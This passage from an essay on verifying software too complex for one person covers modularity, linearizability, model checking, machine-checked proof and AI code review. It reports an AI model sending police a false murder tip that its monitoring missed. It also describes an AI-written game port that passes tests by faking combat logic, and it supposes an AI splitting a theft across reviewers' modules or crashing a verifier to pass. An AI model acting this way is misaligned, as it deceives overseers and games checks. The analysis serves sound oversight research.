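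This delay had little to do with the limits of the human brain. The message was a few sentences long, and anyone who read it next to the web page could have seen that it was false. Sending it also wasn't clearly against the rules. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't forbid it to submit forms. An auditor who checked the tip against each item on that list might have passed it. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

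## Whether modules and teams get round the limit of one mind

Nobody understands all of a large bank's software, but the bank still works. One team maintains the code for deposits and another the code for fees, and each relies on the other's code without having read it. This is a serious objection to the sceptic's argument, whose first premise is that one person can understand only so much. People have long built things too complicated for one person by dividing them into parts that different people understand.

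The objection works only if the parts are separate enough. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, worked out what that means. (This is Herbert Simon, who later helped to test the memory of chess masters.)

### A building full of thermometers

Simon imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the cubicles have very different temperatures. A few hours later, the cubicles in each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building has nearly the same temperature.

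Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track later changes. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Over short periods, each part behaves almost independently of the others. Over long periods, it depends on them only through totals or averages, such as the temperature of the room next door. The bank's software could be like this if the fees team needed only each account's closing balance, not the thousands of steps that produced it.

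Simon thought this condition was common among existing systems, though he admitted that very few conceivable systems meet it. In his parable, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever the phone rings. Tempus adds the parts one by one. Hora makes stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. If there is a 1% chance of a call while either man adds a part, Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. A fuller calculation gives about 2,000. Simon thought evolution favours systems built from stable parts for the same reason.

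Simon's argument gives some reason to expect structure even in a program that no person designed, because an AI that builds itself in small steps also does better if a failed step doesn't ruin the earlier ones. But the program's parts need not match any concept people have. Simon also conceded that the world may look hierarchical partly because people fail to notice whatever isn't. He thought a complex system without a hierarchy might be beyond human powers of memory and calculation. So if each of the sceptic's million threads strongly affected every other, Simon's view would support the sceptic.

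### Half a million pairs

If any of 1,000 parts can affect any other, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs to consider. Hora's watch consists of 111 assemblies: 100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself. Each has ten components, which make 45 pairs, so the total is 111 × 45 = 4,995. The saving grows with the number of parts:

| Parts | Pairs if any part can affect any other | Pairs with groups of ten at every level |
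|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,995 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | about 5 million |

The numbers in the middle column grow with the square of the number of parts, while those on the right stay at about five pairs per part. Five million pairs is still too many for one person, but people can divide them up so that nobody has to consider more than ten components at once. Groups of four would suit the limit that Halford and colleagues found. A system of 1,024 parts would then have 341 groups with six pairs each, or 2,046 pairs, but it would need five levels instead of three.

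Some programmers believed that the effort of understanding a program must grow with the square of its length. In his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra replied that nobody had shown this. He thought the effort need not grow faster than length if programmers used abstraction, which means describing what a part does but not how it does it. He said that programmers who know the "strictly limited size" of their own skulls avoid clever tricks and write only programs that they can manage intellectually.

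Dijkstra looked for a fundamental reason why abstraction couldn't keep the effort down in this way. He found none, so he assumed that it could, and noted that experience had not yet disproved this. He also suggested that, before the end of the 1970s, people would be able to build what were then the most demanding systems almost free of bugs and with a few per cent of the labour they then took. That didn't happen, so good structure is evidently harder to achieve than he hoped.

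Also in 1972, David Parnas showed that the way programmers divide a program into modules, or separate parts, affects how many of them a later change will touch. His example was a program that reads lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by moving words from the front to the back, and prints the results in alphabetical order. The obvious design gives each step its own module, but every module then depends on how the program stores the lines in memory, and a change to the storage means changing them all. Parnas gave the storage its own module, which the others could use only through a few fixed requests, such as one for a particular character of a particular line. A change to the storage then affected only that module.

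In what Parnas called information hiding, each module hides a decision that might change, and other programmers see only its interface, which lists the requests it accepts and what each one does. This also helps reviewers, because they have fewer modules to consider for any one question. But Parnas and Dijkstra were advising people who write programs, and a reviewer has to work with the program as it is.

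### One customer at a time

Even when a module has a narrow interface, two threads can use it at once, so their steps can still interleave. Rajsbaum and Raynal (2018), in *Mastering Concurrent Computing Through Sequential Thinking*, describe half a century of work on this problem. The usual approach starts with a sequential specification, which defines what a shared object does when requests reach it one at a time. For a bank account, depositing a dollar raises the balance by a dollar, and reading the balance returns its current value. Programmers then need a rule for what counts as correct when requests overlap.

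The standard rule is linearizability, which Herlihy and Wing, in *Linearizability*, set out in 1990. A record of requests and replies is linearizable if there is some way to list the requests one after another so that:

1. every reply is the one the sequential specification would give for that list, and
2. a request that finished before another began also comes before it in the list.

If a request is still unfinished when the record ends, one may treat it either as done or as not yet started. In effect, each request seems to happen at a single instant between its start and its finish. Suppose an account holds $200 and every deposit is one dollar:

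| What happens | Is it linearizable? |
|---|---|
| Two deposits overlap, and a later reading gives 202 | Yes, with the deposits in either order |
| Two deposits overlap, and a later reading gives 201 | No, because neither order gives 201 |
| A reading overlaps a deposit and gives 200 | Yes, with the reading first |
| A deposit finishes, then a reading starts and gives 200 | No, because the deposit has to come first |
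| During one slow deposit, a reading gives 201 and a later reading gives 200 | No, because the first reading puts the deposit before both |

Many processors have a pair of instructions that let a thread read a value and later write a new one only if no other thread has written there in the meantime. Suppose cash machines A and B both read a balance of 200, and each tries to add 1. If A writes 201 first, B's attempt to write 201 fails, so B reads the balance again, gets 201 and writes 202.

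A programmer who uses such an account has to consider only two possible orders for two deposits, instead of 20. Ten threads with ten steps each can run in about 2.4 × 10⁹² orders, but if each thread's steps make up one linearizable request, only 10! = 3,628,800 remain.

Herlihy and Wing also proved that a whole system is linearizable if each of its objects is. So if 1,000 people each checked a different object and correctly found it linearizable, the system they make up would be linearizable too, although nobody had looked at more than a thousandth of it. Sequential consistency, an older rule that doesn't require the list to respect real time between threads, lacks this property, because it can hold for each of two objects and fail for the pair.

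This theorem is close to the best support the reply from modules could have, but it covers single requests, not sequences of them. If two customers each check a shared balance before either withdraws, they can still overdraw the account, even though every request is linearizable. Combining the check and the withdrawal in one request would prevent this, but somebody first has to notice that the two steps need to be combined.

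Linearizability also has a drawback when the object is spread over several machines. The bank might keep five copies of a balance and treat a request as complete once three have answered. Any two groups of three share at least one machine, so a read can find the latest completed change even if two machines crash. But if a network failure leaves a cash machine able to reach only two copies, it must either refuse to serve the customer or risk using a wrong balance, however the system is designed. Many large systems therefore let their copies disagree for a while, and their programmers have to think about interleavings again. Rajsbaum and Raynal add that some problems have no sequential specification.

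People who rely on modules also need the specifications to be right, and even the definition of linearizability contained an error. Sela, Herlihy and Petrank (2021) pointed out in *Linearizability* that one symbol in the published version lacked a prime. The error affects the treatment of unfinished requests, which has become more important with newer kinds of memory that keep their contents when the power fails. It probably misled few people, because experts could see what the definition was meant to say, but a program that followed the text exactly would have reproduced the error.

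### When every command took minutes

A linearizable object always gives a correct answer, but the definition sets no limit on how long the answer takes. Modules also compete for resources that their interfaces don't specify, such as processor time and network capacity. *Winter storm STELLA*, by the SNAFUcatchers consortium, describes three incidents that engineers presented at a workshop in New York in March 2017. The consortium included Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University.

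In one case, a normally reliable group of servers was extremely slow to start, and even simple commands on the main server took minutes. Engineers found nothing unusual on that server, the other servers or the network. They switched to a backup, which soon slowed down too. The cause was a separate program that received log messages from the main server. It had begun accepting messages only occasionally, so unsent messages filled the main server's network buffer and the server's logging began to stall.

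Stalled logging would normally have done much less harm, but this server also ran a program that recorded every command the operators typed, partly to give auditors a detailed trail. Each command had to wait while that program tried to write to the log. A reviewer who understood the main server perfectly would have been looking in the wrong place, and the engineers considered a downstream cause only late in their search.

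Another incident arose from the interaction of several parts that each had a sensible purpose. To set up one test server, someone changed the installation instructions to fetch the newest version of Apache, a program that delivers web pages. A routine process that ran every ten minutes picked up the new instructions and began to upgrade several hundred working servers, where the new version failed to start. Some of the monitoring tools also depended on Apache, so the engineers lost them while they were trying to recover. The site kept running on a few servers that had escaped the upgrade because their update process was broken. The engineers had believed that installing one server couldn't affect the others.

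The third incident involved a message service hosted by an outside company. The company's console showed the service as healthy, and its staff said the problem lay elsewhere. The trouble ended after the engineers moved to a new copy of the service. Someone who uses a module without reading its code also depends on what its owners report. The Amazon outage also spread through a service that many others shared.

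A language model is an especially leaky module. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed people who build AI agents for programming. Some said their agents had got better or worse when the provider updated the model, although their own team had changed nothing. Information hiding protects other programmers from a change only if the module still meets its specification, and nobody has an exact specification of what a language model will do.

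SNAFUcatchers begin with "Woods' Theorem", the claim by David Woods of Ohio State that as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any single agent's model of it decreases rapidly. They add that these models also go out of date as the system changes, so people have to work to keep up. Woods's claim has not been proved, unlike Herlihy and Wing's result. The incidents are good evidence that experts' mental models can be wrong in ways that matter, but the companies chose the cases, and nobody measured how accuracy varies with complexity. The engineers also got all three systems working again. And since the claim is about any *single* agent, someone can accept it entirely and still think that teams can manage what individuals cannot.

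### What a team can know

A team can have property assurance that no member could get alone, as the theorem about linearizable objects shows. The team needs correct specifications, a sound rule for combining the results, and very reliable reviewers. If 1,000 reviewers each have a 99.9% chance of being right about their own module, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all are right is about 37%.

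A team can also answer questions that no member could answer alone, as long as somebody knows whom to ask. According to SNAFUcatchers, this requires people to understand the system themselves and to have a good enough idea of how their colleagues understand it. That becomes difficult in a large group. Thirty people form 435 pairs, and the 390 reviewers needed to keep up with Sumner's agents at their peak would form 75,855. People can hold only one conversation at a time, as Simon pointed out, so large organisations divide into departments much as programs divide into modules. Nobody may then be responsible for a question that involves two departments.

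A team may be much better than its members at answering questions but hardly better at thinking of them. In the case of the bank's fees, one programmer knows that the nightly routine puts the largest withdrawals first, and another knows that the bank charges for each withdrawal that leaves the account overdrawn. If a customer's lawyer asked whether the order of withdrawals raised the fees, the two could work out the answer together in minutes. Until someone asks, nobody at the bank knows the answer, although the staff have all the facts between them.

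That is a greater weakness if the system conceals some of what it does. Suppose one module rounds interest down by a fraction of a cent, a second collects the fractions, and a third sends small payments to outside accounts. Three reviewers, each checking one module, might approve all three. A program that had information about how the reviewers divided the work could split a theft the same way. Someone therefore has to follow the money across all three modules. That person needs to understand only a small part of each module, but a reviewer assigned to just one module can't do the job.

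### Ten thousand lines a week

A team can also lose its shared understanding while all its members are still there. In February 2026, Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, called this loss cognitive debt. Programmers already used "technical debt" for shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. Cognitive debt is in people's heads, so the code may be clear even though the team no longer knows what it is supposed to do or how to change it.

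Storey's main example is a team of students building a product in an entrepreneurship course. By the seventh or eighth week, they couldn't make even simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code at first, but when Storey talked it through with them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. In Naur's terms, they had lost the theory of their program.

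The story is plausible, but it is about one team, and Storey doesn't mention how much of the code AI had written, so it can't show that AI makes such losses more common. She suggests that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before the team releases it. A team could follow that rule and still end up like her students, because its members could understand every change separately without knowing how the changes fit together. She also recommends regular meetings to rebuild shared understanding, which seems closer to what the students needed.

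Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 others who build programming agents. They use the term "comprehension debt" for code that developers knowingly accept before they can explain it, change it or maintain it safely. One participant said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that "there is really no way to read it." At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 100 hours, or two and a half 40-hour weeks, to read 20,000 lines.

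Dividing the reading among more people would help with the volume of code, but participants also complained about its structure. Agents tended to add new conditions to long blocks of code instead of reorganising them. One participant found the same 1,000 lines in two places, next to a function that nothing used. Duplicates like these undo information hiding, because a programmer who changes one copy has to know that the other exists. Another participant pointed out that some reasons for a design exist only in colleagues' memories, where an agent can't look them up.

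When a bug appears in code that nobody understands, some teams ask an AI agent to find and fix it, and then rerun the tests. In the survey, 53.9% of respondents rated this as effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices in the study. A larger share, 67.1%, considered it effective to keep the specifications and tests and regenerate the code whenever it needs to change. People would then have less need to understand any particular version of the code, but they would have to understand the specifications and tests better.

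These findings all rely on self-reports. Lyu and colleagues didn't test how well developers understood their code, or compare teams that used agents with teams that didn't. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, and all 20 built the kind of tool they were describing. If anything, that might have made them too optimistic, so their complaints deserve some weight. The interviews show that experienced developers release code they don't understand and worry about it. Researchers still don't know how much understanding teams have lost or how many failures this has caused. Storey lists how to measure cognitive debt as an open question.

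One interviewee thought the worry would pass. He said that when compilers were new, people didn't trust them and wanted to check the machine code, but most people later stopped looking at it. The comparison is partly fair, because programmers do rely on a great deal of code they have never read. But the rules of a programming language largely fix the meaning of the program a compiler translates. Dijkstra stressed that abstraction was meant to create a level at which people could be "absolutely precise". Requests to an agent in ordinary English are seldom precise, and Lyu and colleagues found that agents could turn half-formed requirements into large amounts of plausible code. The agent decides whatever the request left open, and unless it reports those choices, people can find them only in the code or in the program's behaviour.

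## Tools that check properties by proof and by test

People who rely on code that nobody has read need some other reason to think it works. The LessWrong commenter who defended inspection suggested theorem provers and other automatic checkers. These tools check a program against a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. They can follow far more steps than a person can. Some cover everything the program might do, while others check only a sample.

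### Twenty-one situations at the bank

A model checker tries to visit every situation a program can reach. With two one-dollar deposits, the situation depends on the stored balance, how far each cash machine has got, and the number in each machine's own copy. (A machine discards its copy once it has written the new balance.)

| Machines that have written | Stored balance | What else can vary | Situations |
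|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 | Each machine has yet to start, has read 200, or has 201 ready to write | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Only A | 201 | B has yet to start, has read 200 or 201, or has 201 or 202 ready to write | 5 |
| Only B | 201 | The same for A | 5 |
| Both | 201 or 202 | Nothing | 2 |

The checker begins with the situation in which neither machine has started. It lists every situation that one more step could produce, then does the same for each of those, skipping any it has already seen. Here it runs out of new situations after 21. It also compares each one with the specification, which might be "when both machines have finished, the balance is $202". One of the last two situations breaks this rule. Because the checker records how it reached each situation, it can work back to the start and print the steps that lost the dollar.

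If the checker finds no situation that breaks the rule, the program obeys the rule in every possible order, but only for the setup the checker explored, which is two machines, one deposit each and a starting balance of $200.

Adding machines soon produces too many situations to check. Suppose the bank repairs the program so that each deposit takes a single uninterruptible step. Two machines then have four possible situations, but each extra machine doubles the number, so 40 machines have about a trillion. The checker can sometimes treat the machines as interchangeable. It then has to record only how many have finished, which gives 41 situations.

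Partial-order reduction saves work in another way. Two neighbouring steps, one of A's and one of B's, can safely change places unless both use the stored balance and at least one writes to it. Orders that differ only by such swaps lead to the same result, so the checker needs to try just one of them. The 20 orders of the original two deposits fall into four groups:

| What happens | Orders in the group | Final balance |
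|---|---|---|
| A finishes before B reads | 1 | 202 |
| B finishes before A reads | 1 | 202 |
| Both read before either writes, and A writes first | 9 | 201 |
| Both read before either writes, and B writes first | 9 | 201 |

Four runs therefore give the same guarantee as 20.

Some programs have too many situations to check even after such savings, or never stop. Programmers can then use bounded model checking, which explores every run up to a chosen length. *The Virtues of Conflict* (Narayanaswamy, Joshi and Kroening, 2016) explains that any fault this method finds is real, but that it misses faults that appear only in longer runs.

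A checker can also be wrong about short runs. Suppose each cash machine sets a flag to show that it is busy, then checks the other machine's flag and goes ahead only if it isn't set. In every interleaving of these steps, at least one machine sees that the other's flag is set. But the processors in most PCs put a write in a buffer and let the thread carry on before the write reaches memory, so each machine can find the other's flag unset, and both go ahead. A checker that assumed each thread's steps took effect in the order written would approve this program, so Narayanaswamy and colleagues built one that takes the reordering into account.

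### A proof for any number of machines

A model checker that has explored 40 cash machines has proved nothing about 41. Theorem proving can cover any number at once, usually with the help of an invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. For deposits that take a single step, this one works:

balance = 200 + number of finished deposits

The statement that the balance equals $200 plus $1 for each deposit is true at the start, when both sides are $200. Each deposit adds $1 to both sides, so the statement stays true after any number of deposits in any order. When a million machines have each made one deposit, the balance is $1,000,200.

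An attempted proof of the same invariant for the original three-step routine fails at the step that loses the dollar. Suppose B has written 201 and A is about to write 201 too. A's step raises the number of finished deposits from one to two but leaves the balance at 201.

A lock fixes the routine but makes the proof longer. Each machine takes the lock before it reads the balance and releases it after it writes. To show that A's write keeps the invariant true, the proof must also show that the balance hasn't changed since A read it, which depends on only one machine being able to hold the lock at a time. This six-step example needs three statements that support one another. A real program may need thousands, and finding them is often the hardest part of the proof.

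Once a proof checker has confirmed it, a proof of this kind covers every run, whereas a succinct proof of execution covers only one. But the checked proof covers only the property it proves. The invariant above would hold even if the cash machines never finished a deposit. Showing that every deposit eventually finishes requires a separate proof.

### Running the real code in a chosen order

Programmers often give a model checker a short description of a design, because the full program has too many possible states to check. The code can still be wrong even if the design is right. Simulation testing runs the code itself. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, describes a version called deterministic simulation, in which a single thread runs a whole distributed system. The test program sets which simulated thread runs next, how long each action takes and in what order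 messages arrive. Because it controls every source of randomness, programmers can repeat a failed run exactly.

Suppose the test program tosses a coin before each step to decide which cash machine goes next. The final balance is right only if the same machine is chosen for the first three steps, which happens in a quarter of runs. The dollar disappears in the other three-quarters, so the chance that ten runs all miss the fault is about one in a million. At a real bank, where deposits seldom overlap, the fault might take months to show up.

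Some faults are much harder to find. A fault that appears only when each of 20 coin tosses has a particular result will show up in about one run in a million. A failed test proves that a fault exists, but even after many tests pass, there may be a fault in an order the tool hasn't tried.

Amazon Web Services uses all three kinds of checking. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) reports that the company's engineers began using formal specifications and model checking on difficult designs in 2011. They wrote many of the designs in TLA+, a mathematical language that Lamport developed. One reason the paper gives is that people are bad at judging how often supposedly "extremely rare" combinations of events occur in systems that handle millions of requests a second. At one million requests a second, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance per request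 happens about 86 times a day.

Many engineers found TLA+ hard to learn. Since 2019, AWS has developed a language called P, in which programmers describe a design as a set of machines that exchange messages. The team behind Amazon's storage service S3 used P when they changed the service so that anyone reading a file would always get the latest version, and it helped them remove several design bugs early.

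In 2023, the company added a tool called PObserve, which checks logs from the real program against the P specification. So a machine can do part of the trace-reading that would be too much for a human auditor. But PObserve can check only the runs that took place, and only against the rules in the specification.

Brooker and Desai admit that these methods don't handle one important kind of failure well. In a metastable failure, a trigger such as a burst of traffic pushes a system into a state it can't recover from without help, even after the trigger has ended. The queue of expired leases in Amazon's 2025 outage seems to be an example. Engineers can simulate such behaviour, but the tools for doing so are still at an early stage.

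### What Rice's theorem rules out

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits what tools for checking programs can do. It concerns properties of a program's behavior rather than its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

No tool can always tell whether a program ever loses a dollar. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P, with no access to the accounts, and then throws a dollar away. The new program would lose a dollar if P finishes, and only then. If a tool could always tell whether a program loses a dollar, it could therefore tell whether P finishes or runs for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that for every P.

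But the theorem doesn't apply to a tool that may answer "don't know", or to one that handles only certain kinds of programs. Real computers also have finite memories, so a checker could in principle visit every state they can be in. This is rarely practical, since even one kilobyte of memory can hold about 10²⁴⁶⁶ different contents.

Reviewers can also refuse any program that arrives without a proof, which gives developers a reason to write programs whose properties are easy to prove. For example, Cedar is Amazon's language for rules about who may do what, and its designers built it with automatic reasoning in mind. Brooker and Desai report that the team proved various security properties of one implementation. The team then used that implementation to test the faster one that customers run.

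So the theorem supports the sceptic's case less than it seems to. It does mean that nobody can promise in advance to settle every question about a system that was never designed for proof, such as an AI that had built itself out of a jumble of rules of thumb.

### From 20 person-years to 123 libraries

Until recently, the main objection to proof was its cost. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (2023), Huang, Ebersold and colleagues still asked whether machine-checked proof would remain confined to a few expensive, life-critical projects. The usual example of this cost is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to the hardware). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), seL4's 8,700 lines of code needed 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work, or about 435 lines of code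 per person per year.

AI has changed this quickly. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Anthropic's programming tool could complete many difficult proof steps by itself but needed an expert to manage the project. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected proof to become far cheaper and argued that it suits language models unusually well, because the proof checker rejects any nonsense a model writes and the model has to try again.

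In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with the company Theorem. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines of Rocq, the new name for the proof assistant that Gonthier used on the four-colour theorem. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) gives a figure of a billion lines. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need more than 430 years of full-time work to read 180 million lines, but nobody has to read them if the checker is sound.

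The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library random inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers automatically turned each test into a specification, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the test program crash. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that random inputs had missed.

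Claude's proofs are still quite narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply to 239 entry points into the libraries, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They guarantee that the programs exit normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion. The bank's deposit routine could meet this guarantee and still lose a dollar, because writing the wrong balance doesn't make it crash. Claude also proved a stronger result, that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows its published standard.

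A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering everything one Linux program does on x86. Most PCs and many servers use x86, which is much more complicated than RISC-V. The proof is about the program's machine instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced them.

The Anthropic project's test programs had a single thread, which is the most important restriction for the sceptic's argument because a proof about one thread doesn't have to deal with interleavings. AI has made some progress with concurrent code, but so far more in finding faults than in proving their absence. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe the code of another Anthropic tool mathematically,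 using Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed fixes for bugs and race conditions.

Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, call this good news but say it doesn't answer the question "is this code correct?" An AI that writes the model, the specification and the proof may leave something out of all three. They think the hard part is now choosing what to prove and what to assume, rather than writing proofs.

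### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A system can have bugs even when its proof succeeds. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several machines and came with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, ran tests with lost and duplicated messages, and found 16 bugs.

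| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The layer that connects the proved code to the network and the disk | 11 | A server erased its saved data before it had finished saving the new version, so a crash in between lost everything |
| The specification | 2 | A check in one program could never fail |
| The verification tools | 3 | A tool approved any program at all if the prover had crashed |
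| The protocols that the machines follow to coordinate their work | 0 | |

The last row is impressive because the researchers spent more than eight months searching and looked specifically for protocol bugs. They also reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs and found that 12 of the 555 bugs were in protocols. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals directly, since those systems are larger and have many more users. But the result suggests that proof works where people apply it, here to code that has to handle late messages and crashes.

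It also leaves the reviewer less to read. The faulty connecting code and specifications typically ran to only a few hundred lines, while the systems had between 20,000 and 54,000. A reviewer working at 200 lines an hour could read the risky part in a few hours, although noticing the faults in it would take longer. The proved part of Verdi led to a crash when one machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof didn't cover the program's memory use. That bug would have been especially hard to notice by reading the connecting code and specifications.

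The bugs in the specifications are more troubling because they concern what people meant. If a cash machine gets no reply and resends a deposit, the bank should credit it only once. IronFleet's code handled repeated requests correctly, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap, and that linearizability, as they understood it, didn't cover repeated requests. Experts could therefore disagree about what the same specification promised.

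Bugs in these tools matter more now that AI writes the proofs. Kleppmann calls it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past the checker. The serious tool bugs that Fonseca's team found were all outside the core of each verifier, the part that reasons about proofs, but the team hadn't set out to test that part. In IronFleet, the script that ran the verifier misread the verifier's output after a crash and reported success, even for a program that contained an obvious contradiction. An AI that could crash the verifier could have gotten a bad program approved without having to fool it.

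The three systems are good evidence that people can prove things about programs spread over many computers. None of them ran several threads on one machine, so they provide no evidence about threads that share memory. Fonseca and colleagues described proofs about such threads as extremely challenging at the time.

### A zombie with two hit points

Programmers who have no formal specification often use the behaviour of an older program instead, as Sumner did when he ran Bun's existing tests on the new version. Bau (2026) describes in *Hunting Zombies* how an AI can pass such tests without doing what people wanted. His example comes from a contest to translate NetHack, a dungeon game with 442,901 lines of code, into JavaScript.

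The contest uses 88 recorded games, half of them secret. After each key press, the new program should draw the same screen as the original, for about 22,000 screens in all. The test also tracks requests for random numbers to check that they match those in the original game.

In one of the public games, the player's pony bites a zombie and destroys it. The original program rolls the damage, subtracts it from the zombie's hit points, removes the zombie when none are left, and makes the pony a little stronger. One leading entry, Xeophon, has special code for attacks by a saddled pony. It draws the random numbers, ignores them, and deletes the zombie while it still has both of its hit points, without making the pony stronger. The entry passes because the screen and the dice rolls match the original.

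Anyone who read those lines would reject them, but they were among roughly 130,000 that the AI had written. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 16 weeks to read them all. Testing on the secret games revealed the problem with less effort. Xeophon's score was almost perfect on the public games but far lower on the secret ones.

Another contestant, Owen Lockwood, added code to the original game so that after every key press it recorded hidden facts, such as each monster's position and hit points. His AI's version had to record the same facts, and a tool reported the first difference between the two records. With this help, the AI wrote a general routine for fights, which worked for the pony and the zombie as well. Lockwood's entry scored lower overall, but its score dropped much less on the secret games. Bau concludes that people should spend less effort reading such code and more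 effort deciding which hidden facts have to be right and then making them visible.

That seems like good advice, and following it takes much less reading. But Lockwood's tool compares only the facts he chose to record. He also had a great advantage over someone checking a new system, because he could get the right answer for every fact on his list from the original game.

### Rules for an AI that a person could read

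Many of the rules that software should follow aren't written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term "logic bugs" for behaviour that breaks such rules, and notes that they rarely cause the kinds of failure that automatic tools detect. The lost dollar is one example, and the nightly routine that raises customers' fees might be another, depending on what the bank intended. An AI that can act in many situations has far more unwritten rules to break.

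Some rules for an AI could be short and exact, such as "the program sends data only to the addresses on this list" or "no transfer above $100 goes through without a signed approval." A person could review a page of these in an hour. A tool could then try to prove that every message and every payment passes through a small piece of code that enforces the rules, and nobody would need to understand the AI itself.

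Firecracker is a program that runs virtual machines for AWS, and the software inside a virtual machine may be hostile. The Firecracker team proved key properties of the boundary between that software and the computer it runs on. According to Brooker and Desai, these properties hold whatever the software inside tries to do. The proof assumes nothing about that software, so it would still hold if the software had millions of interacting threads. This is probably the best answer to the sceptic based on proof, although it depends on the hardware behaving as the proof assumes.

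Limiting an AI's access doesn't control how it uses the access it has. Claude Haiku submitted a false tip about a murder through an ordinary form on a public website. A rule against submitting any form would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked much useful work. The rule "never submit false information" is shorter and would allow that work, but a tool can't check it without a definition of "false" that covers claims about what a witness saw in Philadelphia. Rules that use "harm" or "deceive" have the same problem. An exact definition would have to describe a large part of the world as well as the program, and would be far too long for one person to judge.

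Developers could train a neural network to recognise harmful conduct and use its output as the definition of harm. The specification would then fit on one line, "the network never flags the AI's conduct as harmful", but its meaning would depend on billions of learned numbers that reviewers would find as hard to understand as the AI itself.

People can test a specification before they rely on it. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that makes random changes to a program and reports any damaged version that still passes verification. In three parts of IronFleet, the tool took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a version that passed despite having lost its protection against repeated requests. Reviewers could test rules for an AI similarly, by collecting examples of conduct that nearly everyone considers wrong and checking that the rules forbid each one. They could easily include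 a false tip to the police now, but before July 2026 someone would have had to think of that example.

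## AI systems that explain and review code for people

An AI can read code for a reviewer who has too much to read and no exact specification to give a proof checker. It can explain what a piece of code does, point out faults, or diagnose problems in a running system. The reviewer then only has to follow the AI's account, and can ask for it to be as short as they like. But the account may contain errors that no proof checker will catch.

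### Thirty lines of Java and a buzzing motor

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, tested the simplest use, explaining code. They gave 20 computer science students six pieces of Java, each about 30 to 70 lines long. For three of the six, the students could ask Google's chatbot Gemini any questions while they read. The students then answered four multiple-choice questions about each piece without Gemini. Every few seconds, a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder buzzed, and the student pressed a button, which people do more slowly when their minds are busier.

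The students reacted 11.2% more slowly in the tasks with Gemini. The difference was 12.7% while they were reading and 6.9% during the questions, when they no longer had access to Gemini. Yet they didn't rate those tasks as significantly harder. They also didn't understand the code any better, averaging 3.22 out of 4 with Gemini and 3.23 without.

These scores are weak evidence that explanations don't help. They were so close to the maximum that the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit, and White and colleagues had written the code without jargon or unfamiliar libraries, the things a reader might most want explained. The slower reactions are more informative. Someone reading code alongside an AI's explanation has to follow both and compare them, which takes attention even when the code is short.

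About a quarter of the students avoided the extra work by reading the explanation instead of the code. One of the others fully trusted Gemini only when its interpretation matched their own. Checking Gemini this way is sensible for 70 lines of code, but nobody can do it for half a million lines.

### As many useful suggestions, and far more to ignore

An AI that looks for faults gives the reviewer something more specific to check. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Many included replacement code that the developer could accept unchanged. Developers adopted 56.5% of these suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents.

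The AI agents made many more suggestions, however. Multiplying the totals by the adoption rates gives the approximate numbers in the third column:

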